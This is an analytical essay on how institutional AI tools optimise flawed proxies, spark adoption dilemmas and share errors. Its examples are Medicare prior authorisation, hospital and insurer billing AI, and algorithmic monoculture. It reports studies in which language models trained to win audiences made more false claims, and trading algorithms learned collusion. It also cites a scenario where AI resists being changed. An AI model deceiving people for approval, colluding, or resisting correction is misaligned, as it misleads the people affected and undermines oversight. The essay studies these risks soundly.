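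The pilot is meant to refuse wasteful or harmful care and pay for the rest. Averted spending is a proxy for the first aim and omits the second. Before any safeguards apply, a company earns as much for refusing a patient a useful injection as for refusing a useless one at the same price. What the companies' software optimises may differ from this incentive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, notes that little is known about the AI systems, and it is difficult to infer their objectives from denials.

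CMS has tried to close the gap with other measures besides a clinician's review of each denial. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS audits decisions, pays inaccurate companies less and may remove the worst from the pilot. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense, and the company is paid only once per patient. The company also loses its payment for any denial that the patient or doctor successfully appeals.

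The pay reductions look too small to deter a company from issuing more denials. EFF found in the released records that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10%. If every denial saves the same amount and none is overturned, a company could make up for a 10% cut by issuing about 11% more denials. Appeals or the prospect of losing the contract might still deter it. But appeals protect only those who file them, and a patient in pain may give up or pay privately instead.

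The evidence on denials is incomplete. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. In Texas, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, 62% of requests passed on first submission and 84% after physician review. Innovaccer (2026), the company responsible for Ohio, puts its approval rate at about 80%. In 2024, private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests.

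These rates can't show whether the denials were wrong. CMS chose the 13 services because it considered them prone to waste and fraud, so a good reviewer would also deny more requests than usual. Doctors were also new to the paperwork, which may have led to more denials. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, even though it would have earned nothing on those requests.

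Delays are easier to establish. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get a single spinal injection, because he learned on his first trip that he needed approval. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that in a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two weeks.

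CMS itself complained about the companies' performance. Hanson describes letters that it sent between January and March to four of the six:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all.
- Innovaccer's online portal had missed its extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payments.
- Virtix, in Washington, showed "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the rules.

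Only the complaint about Virtix concerns something we would expect from the payment scheme. A broken portal is a malfunction, and Genzeon and Zyter blamed the rushed start for most of their problems. As Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

A background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) alleges that companies often meet the three-day deadline by issuing an initial denial, which forces the doctor to resubmit. The company's record then looks punctual while the patient keeps waiting. If true, this would be a clear case of adversarial Goodhart. But the paper is a partisan source that supported a motion to repeal WISeR, and companies have some reason to avoid this tactic because they bear the cost of resubmissions.

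CMS's main defence is that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so refusing them protects patients as well as saving money. The old arrangement also rewarded a bad proxy, the number of services provided. Even Yaver (2026), who is highly critical of WISeR in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, grants that paying doctors for each service encourages them to order too many. Hospitals' own AI billing tools may add to the cost. Medicare is therefore setting an incentive to refuse care against an incentive to provide it. The two could balance, but nothing in the payment scheme ensures that they do so at the right level of care.

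Independent doctors could settle much of this by reviewing a random sample of denials and counting how many patients met Medicare's criteria. CMS's audits should contain similar information. In June 2026, however, House Democrats complained in a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot. In July a Senate motion to take up the repeal failed 46–50. The pilot's funding now depends on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December.

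### Why better optimisers may widen the gap

Part I of *What failure looks like* explains why Christiano expects gaps like these to grow. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. A clinic that wants higher satisfaction scores can send patients a thousand versions of a message and keep whichever works best. If it wants those patients to be healthier in twenty years, it can't wait to see which version worked, so it has to understand what makes people healthy. Machine learning makes trial and error much easier, so it helps more with goals that can be measured easily and soon than with goals like long-term health.

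Christiano expects the proxies to serve people well at first. Police forces might reduce complaints by policing better, and only later by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. People would notice some of these problems and improve the proxies. But as the systems grow more complex, fixing the proxies would become too hard for unaided human reasoning. People would hand that job to optimisers too, and those optimisers would again pursue something easy to measure. Wealth and other indicators could keep rising for a long time, leaving even well-informed people unsure whether anything was wrong.

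*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned this story. One objection is that a widening gap need not make anyone worse off. If AI makes clinics ten times better at raising satisfaction and twice as good at improving health, patients gain both ways. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests that if satisfaction and health compete for the same staff time, pursuing one can reduce the other. A tool that frees up staff time may improve both.

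Another objection is that AI is no longer confined to easily measured goals. A doctor can ask an LLM to explain a treatment honestly and in plain words, and it will usually make a good attempt, although nobody has written a formula for honesty. This weakens Christiano's contrast, but the human ratings that developers use to train LLMs are also an easily measured proxy. A patient may rate a reassuring explanation higher than an accurate one.

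Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like existing problems that societies have long lived with, such as corporate lobbying. The story therefore needs a reason why people could not change course later. Sam Clarke (2020) suggested several in *Clarifying "What failure looks like" (part 1)*. Competition may punish whoever stops first, powerful people may profit from the bad proxies, and society may come to depend on the systems. People may also reasonably doubt whether things have got worse, and the AI systems may resist being changed. Clarke compares this with the adoption of farming, which arguably made most people's lives worse. But farming societies outproduced their neighbours and lost the skills they would have needed to go back. The comparison shows that a society can get stuck this way, but not that AI tools will cause it to.

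### The case for proxies

A more philosophical objection is that people, too, always act on proxies for what they value. A doctor without a risk score still relies on how ill a patient looks or how insistently they ask for help, and these signs can be just as biased. Nobody writes them down, so nobody can audit them as Obermeyer and colleagues audited the software. Explicit measures also tend to predict better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' judgement with formulas and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Prediction is only part of a decision, but on this evidence, a flaw in a tool's proxy is not enough to show that people would do better without the tool.

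Whether a useful proxy becomes harmful when it is optimised harder depends partly on the kind of errors it contains. In a simple model, the measure equals the true goal plus an error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. With such errors, choosing a surgeon with a higher survival rate still means getting a better surgeon on average, though not by as much as the rate suggests.

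The result can reverse if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. Under some such distributions, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the very highest scores. Suppose a hospital ranks patients by recorded spending, and typing errors have added three zeros to a few records. The top half of the list would still include many sick patients, but the top five might all be typing errors. These records would do little harm if a clerk worked through the whole list, but an optimiser searching for the single highest score would pick one of them.

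If step 2 means only that proxies are imperfect, it is almost certainly true but not very worrying. For the argument to work, the gap between proxy and purpose must be large enough to matter once many institutions' decisions add up. The gap was that large for the cost-based risk score, at least until its makers and critics worked out a better objective. WISeR's payment scheme gives companies a reason to depart from its purpose, but we can't know how often they have done so until someone checks the denials against patients' records.

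## Adoption that is rational for each and costly for all

Step 3 of the argument is that each institution is right to adopt its tool, given what the others do. If so, telling institutions to choose more carefully won't help much, because each is already choosing well. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, explains how good individual choices can leave everyone worse off. US hospitals and health insurers may be a real example of this.

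### The adoption dilemma

Suppose a hospital and an insurer argue over how much the insurer should pay. Either can buy an AI tool that costs 1 and transfers 3 from the other side to the buyer. The numbers in this table are invented, and each cell lists the hospital's result first.

| | Insurer abstains | Insurer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital abstains** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **Hospital adopts** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

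If the insurer abstains, the hospital gains 2 by adopting and nothing by abstaining. If the insurer adopts, the hospital loses 1 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. Adopting is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does. The same is true for the insurer, so both adopt and each loses 1. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, though both would prefer that neither had a tool.

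The hospital's choice also has an externality, an effect on someone who took no part in the decision. In the table, it falls on the insurer. An actual insurer may recover its losses by raising premiums, which passes the costs to employers and patients, who also took no part in the decision.

Adoption creates a dilemma only if the tool mostly transfers money between the two sides. Let c be the tool's cost, t the amount it takes from the other side, and b what it saves the user in other ways, such as staff time. If b + t is greater than c, each side does better by adopting, whatever the other does. When both adopt, the transfers cancel, so both end up worse off only if b is less than c. A tool that saves more than it costs can benefit both sides, even if they also use it against each other.

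### Hospitals, insurers and billing codes

US insurers usually pay a hospital a set amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group. A secondary diagnosis, such as anaemia after childbirth, can move the patient into a better-paid group. Human coders used to search medical records for these diagnoses. Now AI "scribes" turn conversations between doctors and patients into detailed notes, and coding tools search the notes and laboratory results for conditions to bill. Insurers use AI to flag claims and sometimes to "downcode" them, paying a lower rate than the hospital requested.

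Hospitals and insurers each describe their AI tools as a defence against the other's. The finance chief of HCA, the largest publicly traded US hospital chain, called its AI a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers" (Roy and S K, Reuters, March 2026). Insurers give the opposite account in KFF Health News' *Insurers Blame Hospitals' Use Of AI, 'Aggressive' Coding For Price Spikes*, and plan to use more AI against hospitals' coding. Both could be right, since in the table a side that abstains loses most when the other has adopted.

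The best-known attempt to measure the effect comes from insurers. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, which, according to BenefitsPRO (2026), belongs to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and some of its member insurers. Those insurers would benefit from a finding that hospitals overcharge.

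The researchers measured the share of admissions that hospitals coded as complex. In the tenth of hospitals where this share grew most, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. This difference shows little by itself, because every sample has a fastest-growing tenth. They also compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex cases had not changed. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and they attributed about a fifth of the rise to coding. But that comparison can't distinguish more thorough coding from sicker patients.

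The evidence on childbirth is more informative. In hospitals where anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions with this diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, anaemia diagnoses barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.2%. About half of the rise in the first group brought it level with the other hospitals, as we would expect if it had been missing cases. The other half is harder to explain that way. One insurer audited a hospital system where the rate had jumped from 2.9% to 23.5%, and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. That looks like inflated billing, although the system was an extreme case and the insurer's own obstetrician helped to judge the cases.

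The headline figure is much less well supported. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release *New BCBSA Research* put the nationwide cost at about $2.3 billion, made up of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Payer study* (2026) reported this as a three-year total, but the press release did not state the period or show the calculation. The technical brief covers only inpatient care.

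The link to AI is also weak. Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) points out that the study did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* compares one facility that had announced a switch to AI with others in its state. That facility's complexity rating rose by 6.7%, compared with 0.9% at the others, but a single facility could easily be unusual. Complex coding was also already growing years before these tools existed.

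*Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) describes a newer analysis by the association, which estimated $942 million in added costs through 2025. *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, which a tool can sometimes infer from a single laboratory value. The $942 million estimate covers the association's member insurers from 2023, so it isn't directly comparable with the nationwide figure.

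Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in complex coding to an older and sicker population, changes in coding rules, and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital wards. It also accuses insurers of downcoding claims without reading the medical records, and of describing their own members as sicker when that raises the insurers' income. The association's explanations could plausibly account for the general trend, but they don't explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled at some hospitals and stayed flat at others. Shawn Stack of HFMA gives a better reply to that finding, noting that doctors often treat anaemia with iron or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong.

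### Separating better records from inflated bills

Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the dispute:

- **Medical records.** Independent doctors could review a random sample from before and after a hospital adopted a tool, without knowing which were which. For anaemia, they could check whether newly diagnosed patients had blood counts as low as those of earlier ones.
- **Adoption dates.** Hospitals adopt tools at different times. If AI causes the change, coding should shift soon after each hospital's own start date, and not at hospitals that are still waiting.
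- **Diagnoses that don't pay.** A tool that improves records should also find missing diagnoses that leave the bill unchanged, and remove unsupported ones that raise it. If it adds only profitable codes, its objective is probably revenue.

The problem would remain even if the tools were perfectly accurate and nobody cheated. Suppose an insurer pays $12,000 for a complex admission and $8,000 for a simple one. A hospital with 100 patients, half of them coded as complex, receives $1 million. If a tool correctly recodes ten of the simple cases as complex, the hospital receives $1.04 million for treating the same patients. The insurer could cut all its prices by just under 4% to bring the total back to $1 million, but a hospital without the tool, like the lone abstainer in the table, would then receive only about $962,000 for the same work.

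Something like this may already be happening. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (April 2026) draws on a private workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and government. It concludes that hospitals' use of AI is raising medical spending, and would do so even if bills were coded accurately. It also warns that broad payment cuts may hurt providers without AI tools, and those providers tend to be smaller, rural and independent.

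Workshop participants also described "bot wars" over prior authorisation, in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request. AI may make requests cheaper for each organisation to handle, but the institute found no reduction in costs for the whole system. These are reports from people in the industry, not measurements of total costs, and they don't establish that b is less than c.

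In the Becker's report *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, Cleveland Clinic's finance chief says that insurers initially deny more than 15% of the clinic's claims, but less than 2% after appeals. If so, the two sides seem to waste a great deal of effort, since insurers end up paying nearly all the claims.

But the same technology can also save both sides work. The institute cites a trial at Cleveland Clinic of a tool that helps complete requests for medicines. Its maker, Optum, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials due to missing information. Independent researchers have not yet confirmed such results on a large scale, but a tool like this could let both sides avoid the dilemma.

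Tim Noel, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, said in June that the effect on costs is real but "will get to saturation", according to *UnitedHealthcare CEO*, another report by Becker's. This is plausible, since the share of patients a hospital codes as complex can't exceed 100%. However, costs may stay at the higher level after they stop rising. UnitedHealthcare's parent company also sells AI coding software to hospitals through Optum, and more than 100 hospital systems use it. The group therefore earns money from the hospitals' side of the contest while paying for the insurers' side.

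### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what competition does to AI models themselves by training language models to win over an audience. Billing data can't easily show this effect. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check whether the trained models' messages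 misrepresented the source material or contained other harmful content.

The table gives some of the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference between the trained model and the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
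| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Across both models and training methods, the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. The persuasive effect also held for real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 pairs.

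Sellers with these win rates face something like the adoption dilemma. If only one seller uses the trained Llama model, it wins about 56% of the simulated choices. If its rival adopts the same model, each should go back to winning about half, but buyers now read more false claims.

The absolute rates are mostly low, though, and the results depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of giving them biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but false claims in elections didn't change on average. The audience also couldn't check any facts or return a disappointing product. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model optimises for the approval of people who can't verify its claims. Competition gives companies a reason to train models this way, but a monopolist seeking more sales might do it too.

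### What efficiency leaves out

The adoption table lists payoffs in money, but an institution can also lose its independence by adopting a tool. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) argues that economic reasoning tends to miss this kind of loss. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans even when others are hostile.

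Ngo gives three reasons. Economists find it hard to put a price on things that belong to a whole group, such as trust or national identity. They usually ask what is best in present conditions, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. And they treat everything as exchangeable for money, although some institutions work only because certain things are not for sale. For example, a leader can't be trusted if their integrity is for sale.

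One of Ngo's five case studies is free trade. Moving manufacturing abroad made goods cheaper, but the United States came to rely on Chinese production even for military supplies. Ngo acknowledges that mutual dependence may make war less likely, but thinks the United States gave up more autonomy than China did.

A hospital that replaces its coders with a supplier's software gives up some autonomy too. A single hospital could still switch to another supplier or rebuild its team, but this would be much harder if every hospital had dismissed its coders.

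Readers of Ngo's essay raised good objections. Some pointed out that economists already study trust, threats and commitments, often with models in which people deal with each other repeatedly. Another argued that a country can pay directly to keep factories it might need, without giving up trade. By the same logic, a hospital could keep a few trained coders as insurance. Ngo presents the case studies as neglected considerations, not decisive arguments, and does not try to show that the lost autonomy usually outweighs the gains. His argument gives a reason to expect adoption to be hard to reverse, which bears on step 5 as well as step 3.

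### When competition helps outsiders

A dilemma for competitors can be good for everyone else. Two shops on the same street would both earn more if neither cut its prices, but each can win customers by cutting them. Both end up with lower profits, and their customers pay less. Their dilemma has the same structure as the one in the adoption table, and most people are glad that the shops can't escape it.

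Competition can even help when every available AI model is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who consults several models, each with its own aims. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the models' aims comes close to the user's own:

u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + constant

Here u is the value to the user of action a when the state of the world is y, each U is the value that one of the k models assigns to that action in that state, and no weight w is negative. Under this condition and some further assumptions, the paper proves that in equilibrium the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

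Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two models' objectives both include the patient's welfare, but each adds one point for prescribing its sponsor's drug. Averaging these objectives gives each drug half a point, so the bias no longer favours either. Intuitively, if one model hides the rival drug's advantages, the other has an incentive to reveal them.

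In the same example, this would fail if the best treatment were no drug at all, because both models would then share a bias towards prescribing something, which no weighted average removes. Institutions that rely on the same model could likewise share errors that averaging doesn't remove, which creates a second kind of adoption dilemma. The theorem also assumes that the user understands how the models behave. In one version, the user tests each model and chooses the one that gives the best results. El and Zou's simulated buyers, by contrast, could judge only how appealing a pitch was.

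Competition is therefore most likely to benefit outsiders when they choose between the competitors, can judge the results, and have options with different faults. It is likely to harm them when the competitors mainly take money from each other, or when someone else pays. Hospital billing seems to do badly on most of these points, because patients rarely choose how a hospital codes their illness, and employers pay through premiums a year later.

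Public rules can change the incentives. In the adoption table, abstaining would become the better choice if each tool carried a charge of more than 2, or if a payment rule cut the transfer from 3 to below 1. Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured adjusting the prices of medical services, which could have a similar effect if it removed the reward for extra codes. Companies can also refuse to supply a tool for some uses. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's system blocked the job, but they found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

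Step 3 is plausible for hospitals and insurers, since each has good reasons to adopt AI whatever the other does. It is also plausible for investment funds that trade against each other, although savers may benefit if competition between the funds lowers fees. Courts and planning offices don't compete in this way, but the people who appear before them do. A law firm whose opponent uses AI to produce twice as many arguments may need AI to answer them, and the judge may then need AI to read all the arguments.

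## Many institutions relying on the same model

The first half of step 4 of the argument is that institutions' errors add up, instead of cancelling out, because the institutions share models. They may all use the same model, or different models with common parts, such as training data.

Investment is a hard test of this claim because investors can profit from correcting shared mistakes. If most funds overvalue a company, a fund that does its own research can make money by betting against them. There is no similar profit in noticing that many hospitals use the same flawed risk score. If shared errors last even in finance, they are probably worse elsewhere.

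### How a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming. A region that grows a single variety of wheat does well until a disease kills that variety. By analogy, a shared algorithm might work well in normal times and fail everywhere at once in a crisis. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm in normal times too.

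In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The employers choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each employer can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm. The two employers' staff make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

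By the theorem, if the errors in rankings meet two conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff but makes the hires worse. Each employer does best by using it, whatever the other does, but the two people hired would be better on average if neither employer used it.

The same model can describe two venture capital funds that each back one of three start-ups, worth 2, 1 and 0. The numbers here are illustrative. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, so a lower φ means a more accurate ranking. Here φ is 0.50 for each fund's own analysts and 0.46 for the shared algorithm, so the analysts put the best start-up first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the start-up that a fund backs.

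| | Other fund uses its analysts | Other fund uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund uses its analysts** | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| **Fund uses the algorithm** | 1.277 | 1.236 |

In both columns the fund does better with the algorithm, so both funds adopt it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would have got if neither had adopted it. This is the same kind of trap as in the simple adoption table for hospitals and insurers, but here the loss comes entirely from both funds using the same ranking, and neither takes anything from the other by buying a tool.

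The fund that chooses first gains from the switch, since its pick is worth 1.472 on average with the algorithm and 1.429 with analysts. The fund that chooses second loses more, since the average value of its pick falls from 1.054 if both funds use their own analysts to 1.000 if both use the shared ranking. The two funds together do best, with a total of 2.505, if one uses the algorithm and the other keeps its analysts.

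The proof of the theorem starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. If an employer's rival uses this algorithm, the employer does better relying on its own staff. When the two rankings disagree about who is best, the employer can still hire its first choice, and first choices tend to be better than second choices. Now suppose the algorithm gradually improves. At some point its greater accuracy exactly offsets the lost independence, and the employer does equally well either way. But an employer that relies on its staff does worse against a rival using the algorithm than against one using staff, because the rival with the algorithm more often takes the best candidate. At this point, therefore, if both employers use the algorithm, both are worse off than if it didn't exist. A very slight further improvement gives each a reason to adopt it and still leaves both worse off.

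The theorem shows only that this can happen. In the venture capital example, it happens only if the algorithm's φ is between about 0.45 and 0.47. A better algorithm would benefit both funds, and only one fund would find a worse one worth using. The loss is also small, at about 0.5%, though Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a case where it is about 4%. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under some conditions it helps.

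The example also leaves out prices. Two funds can't both be the sole backer of a start-up, but they can both buy shares in a listed company, and each purchase pushes the price up. Still, Kleinberg and Raghavan's point that such losses are hard to notice applies more widely. No crisis draws attention to them, and each institution can correctly say that its new tool is better than its old method.

### A limit on the loss

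Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bounded the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* for any number of firms and sources of advice. The price of anarchy is the best total value the firms could achieve with the advice available, divided by their total in the worst equilibrium. They proved that this ratio is at most 2, so the firms get at least half of the best total in any equilibrium. In the venture capital example, the ratio is about 1.01.

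In equilibrium, the firms together get at least half the value they would get under the best arrangement. Some of the candidates they would hire under the best arrangement may already be gone when each firm's turn comes in the equilibrium. If those candidates account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium already contains at least half the value, because some firm hired them. If they account for less than half, each firm could switch to the advice it would use in the best arrangement and expect to get its share of the rest. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be doing at least that well.

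Losing half would still be terrible, but the example that comes close to that loss is contrived. With ten funds, it would have 1,024 companies, only two of which are worth anything. All ten funds follow one shared ranking, which always puts the best company first and the rest in random order.

The bound rests on two assumptions that matter for investment and for step 2 of the argument. The first is that no choice has a negative value, but investments can lose money. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that when negative values are possible, the best total can be positive while the equilibrium total is negative. The second is that the sources of advice are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the bound rises from 2 to 5, and without a limit the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.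 A tool that optimises a bad proxy may well put some pairs in the wrong order systematically, as the cost-based risk score did with Black and White patients. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about noisy tools than about tools that optimise the wrong thing.

### Failing at every institution

Relying on the same model may harm the people whom institutions judge, as well as the institutions themselves, because the same people may get bad outcomes everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed people independently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would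 reject one good applicant in 1,000. If all three actually reject 20 in 1,000, the measure is 20.

In tests on three datasets, models that shared training data failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results. Homogenisation was higher when developers trained only a simple final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. These models were small by the standards of 2026, but the mixed results are a good reason not to infer too much from OpenAI's large market share in finance.

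Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms exclude more people. If employers have 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will miss out however many algorithms are used. Even when employers share an algorithm, an applicant rejected for one job may get the next, because the people ranked higher have already been hired. Using many algorithms does not necessarily protect candidates either. A candidate whom every employer ranks second can miss out everywhere if each employer has a different favourite.

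This argument is convincing for jobs, at least while the number of vacancies is fixed, but less so for loans. A bank may lend to everyone whose score is high enough, so a good applicant with a low score from a shared model could be refused everywhere without anyone else getting the loan instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent algorithms would give more people a chance under a fixed threshold, but reply that this assumes there are more places to fill, which may be true in lending.

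### A simulated market run by language models

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested whether LLMs from different companies make similar choices. They simulated a market in which 50 AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to send, hired from up to 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. The agents used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each trucking firm had limited capacity and raised its price when demand was high.

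On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 agents made the same firm their first choice, and agents from all three companies had the same favourite. Much of this agreement then disappeared as the favourite ran out of space and became expensive, and agents tried other firms, including new ones without customer ratings. In the standard set-up, the three most popular trucking firms' share of first choices fell from 79% on the first day to a smoothed average of 42% by the end, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. Meanwhile, the average price paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the customers' net benefit halved.

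Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect on concentration, although with only five runs the researchers could have missed a modest one. Showing the agents how much capacity each trucking firm had left cut concentration by about a third and doubled the customers' net benefit.

In one of the simulated markets, the agents' favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable established firms, a sensible choice that human managers might have made too. The problem was that too many agents made it at once. Humans may be better at avoiding this. Ezaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ballestero and colleagues (2026) in which LLMs kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by choosing differently from each other, whereas people learned to choose differently.

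Funds face a similar problem when they crowd into the same investment, since they may be unable to sell it quickly without driving down the price. Knowing how crowded an investment is might help them, as knowing about capacity helped the agents. But funds have good reasons to keep their positions secret.

### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Shared errors can also arise while algorithms learn. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders know what an asset is really worth. If they compete hard, their trades push the price towards that value and most of their profit disappears. They would all earn more by trading cautiously, at the expense of other investors. In the simulation, the traders were simple programs that learned by trial and error and could not communicate with each other.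 They learned to trade cautiously.

They did so in two ways. In calm markets where prices respond weakly to information, the programs learned something like a threat. If the price moved too far, which suggested that one of them had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while and lost profit. This discouraged any of them from trading aggressively first.

In noisier markets the programs never learned this threat, but a flaw in how they learned still made them cautious. Aggressive trading has more variable results. A program that made an unlucky loss this way stopped trading aggressively, so it never gathered the results that would have shown the loss was luck. Programs that started with good luck continued only until a bad result made them stop too. Because all the programs made this error, they all traded too little, and other investors could learn less about the asset's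 value from its price.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that these programs had none. That distinction may matter to a court, but other investors lose the same amount either way. The second route is more interesting for step 4 because it shows identical learners making identical mistakes, which they have little reason to correct since they benefit from them.

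A more serious doubt is whether real funds would behave like this. The simulation used very simple programs and gave every trader the same one with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say that this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also argue that no trader would choose a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would fall. This seems to overestimate funds' restraint, since they spend heavily to get ahead of each other even when the advantage is brief.

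### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding means ignoring one's own information and copying others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment on herding with LLMs in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Participants take turns trading an asset. Each gets a private clue about the asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. The LLMs followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The LLMs disregarded their clue because of earlier trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

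This is good news about copying, but institutions that share a model can make the same mistake without copying each other. Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, say that shared models were not their focus. Each participant in their experiment had a different clue. Funds that ask one model about the same company, using the same news and accounts, may have no independent clues.

In one variation of the experiment, a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, and the LLMs made very few rational decisions. The four models came from three companies, but they had presumably all learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, which would make this a shared error. People might make the same mistake, but probably not all at once and with the same amount of money.

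Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund, where withdrawals by some make it riskier for others to stay. When the fund's investment could fail, simple trial-and-error learners withdrew too often, even if staying was the better bet, because a few bad experiences put them off. LLMs handled the risk of failure well, but when the right choice depended on what others would do, they disagreed with each other even with identical instructions. Using the same model therefore doesn't guarantee the same decision. When each LLM received a slightly different private clue about the fund, their beliefs about one another became more alike.

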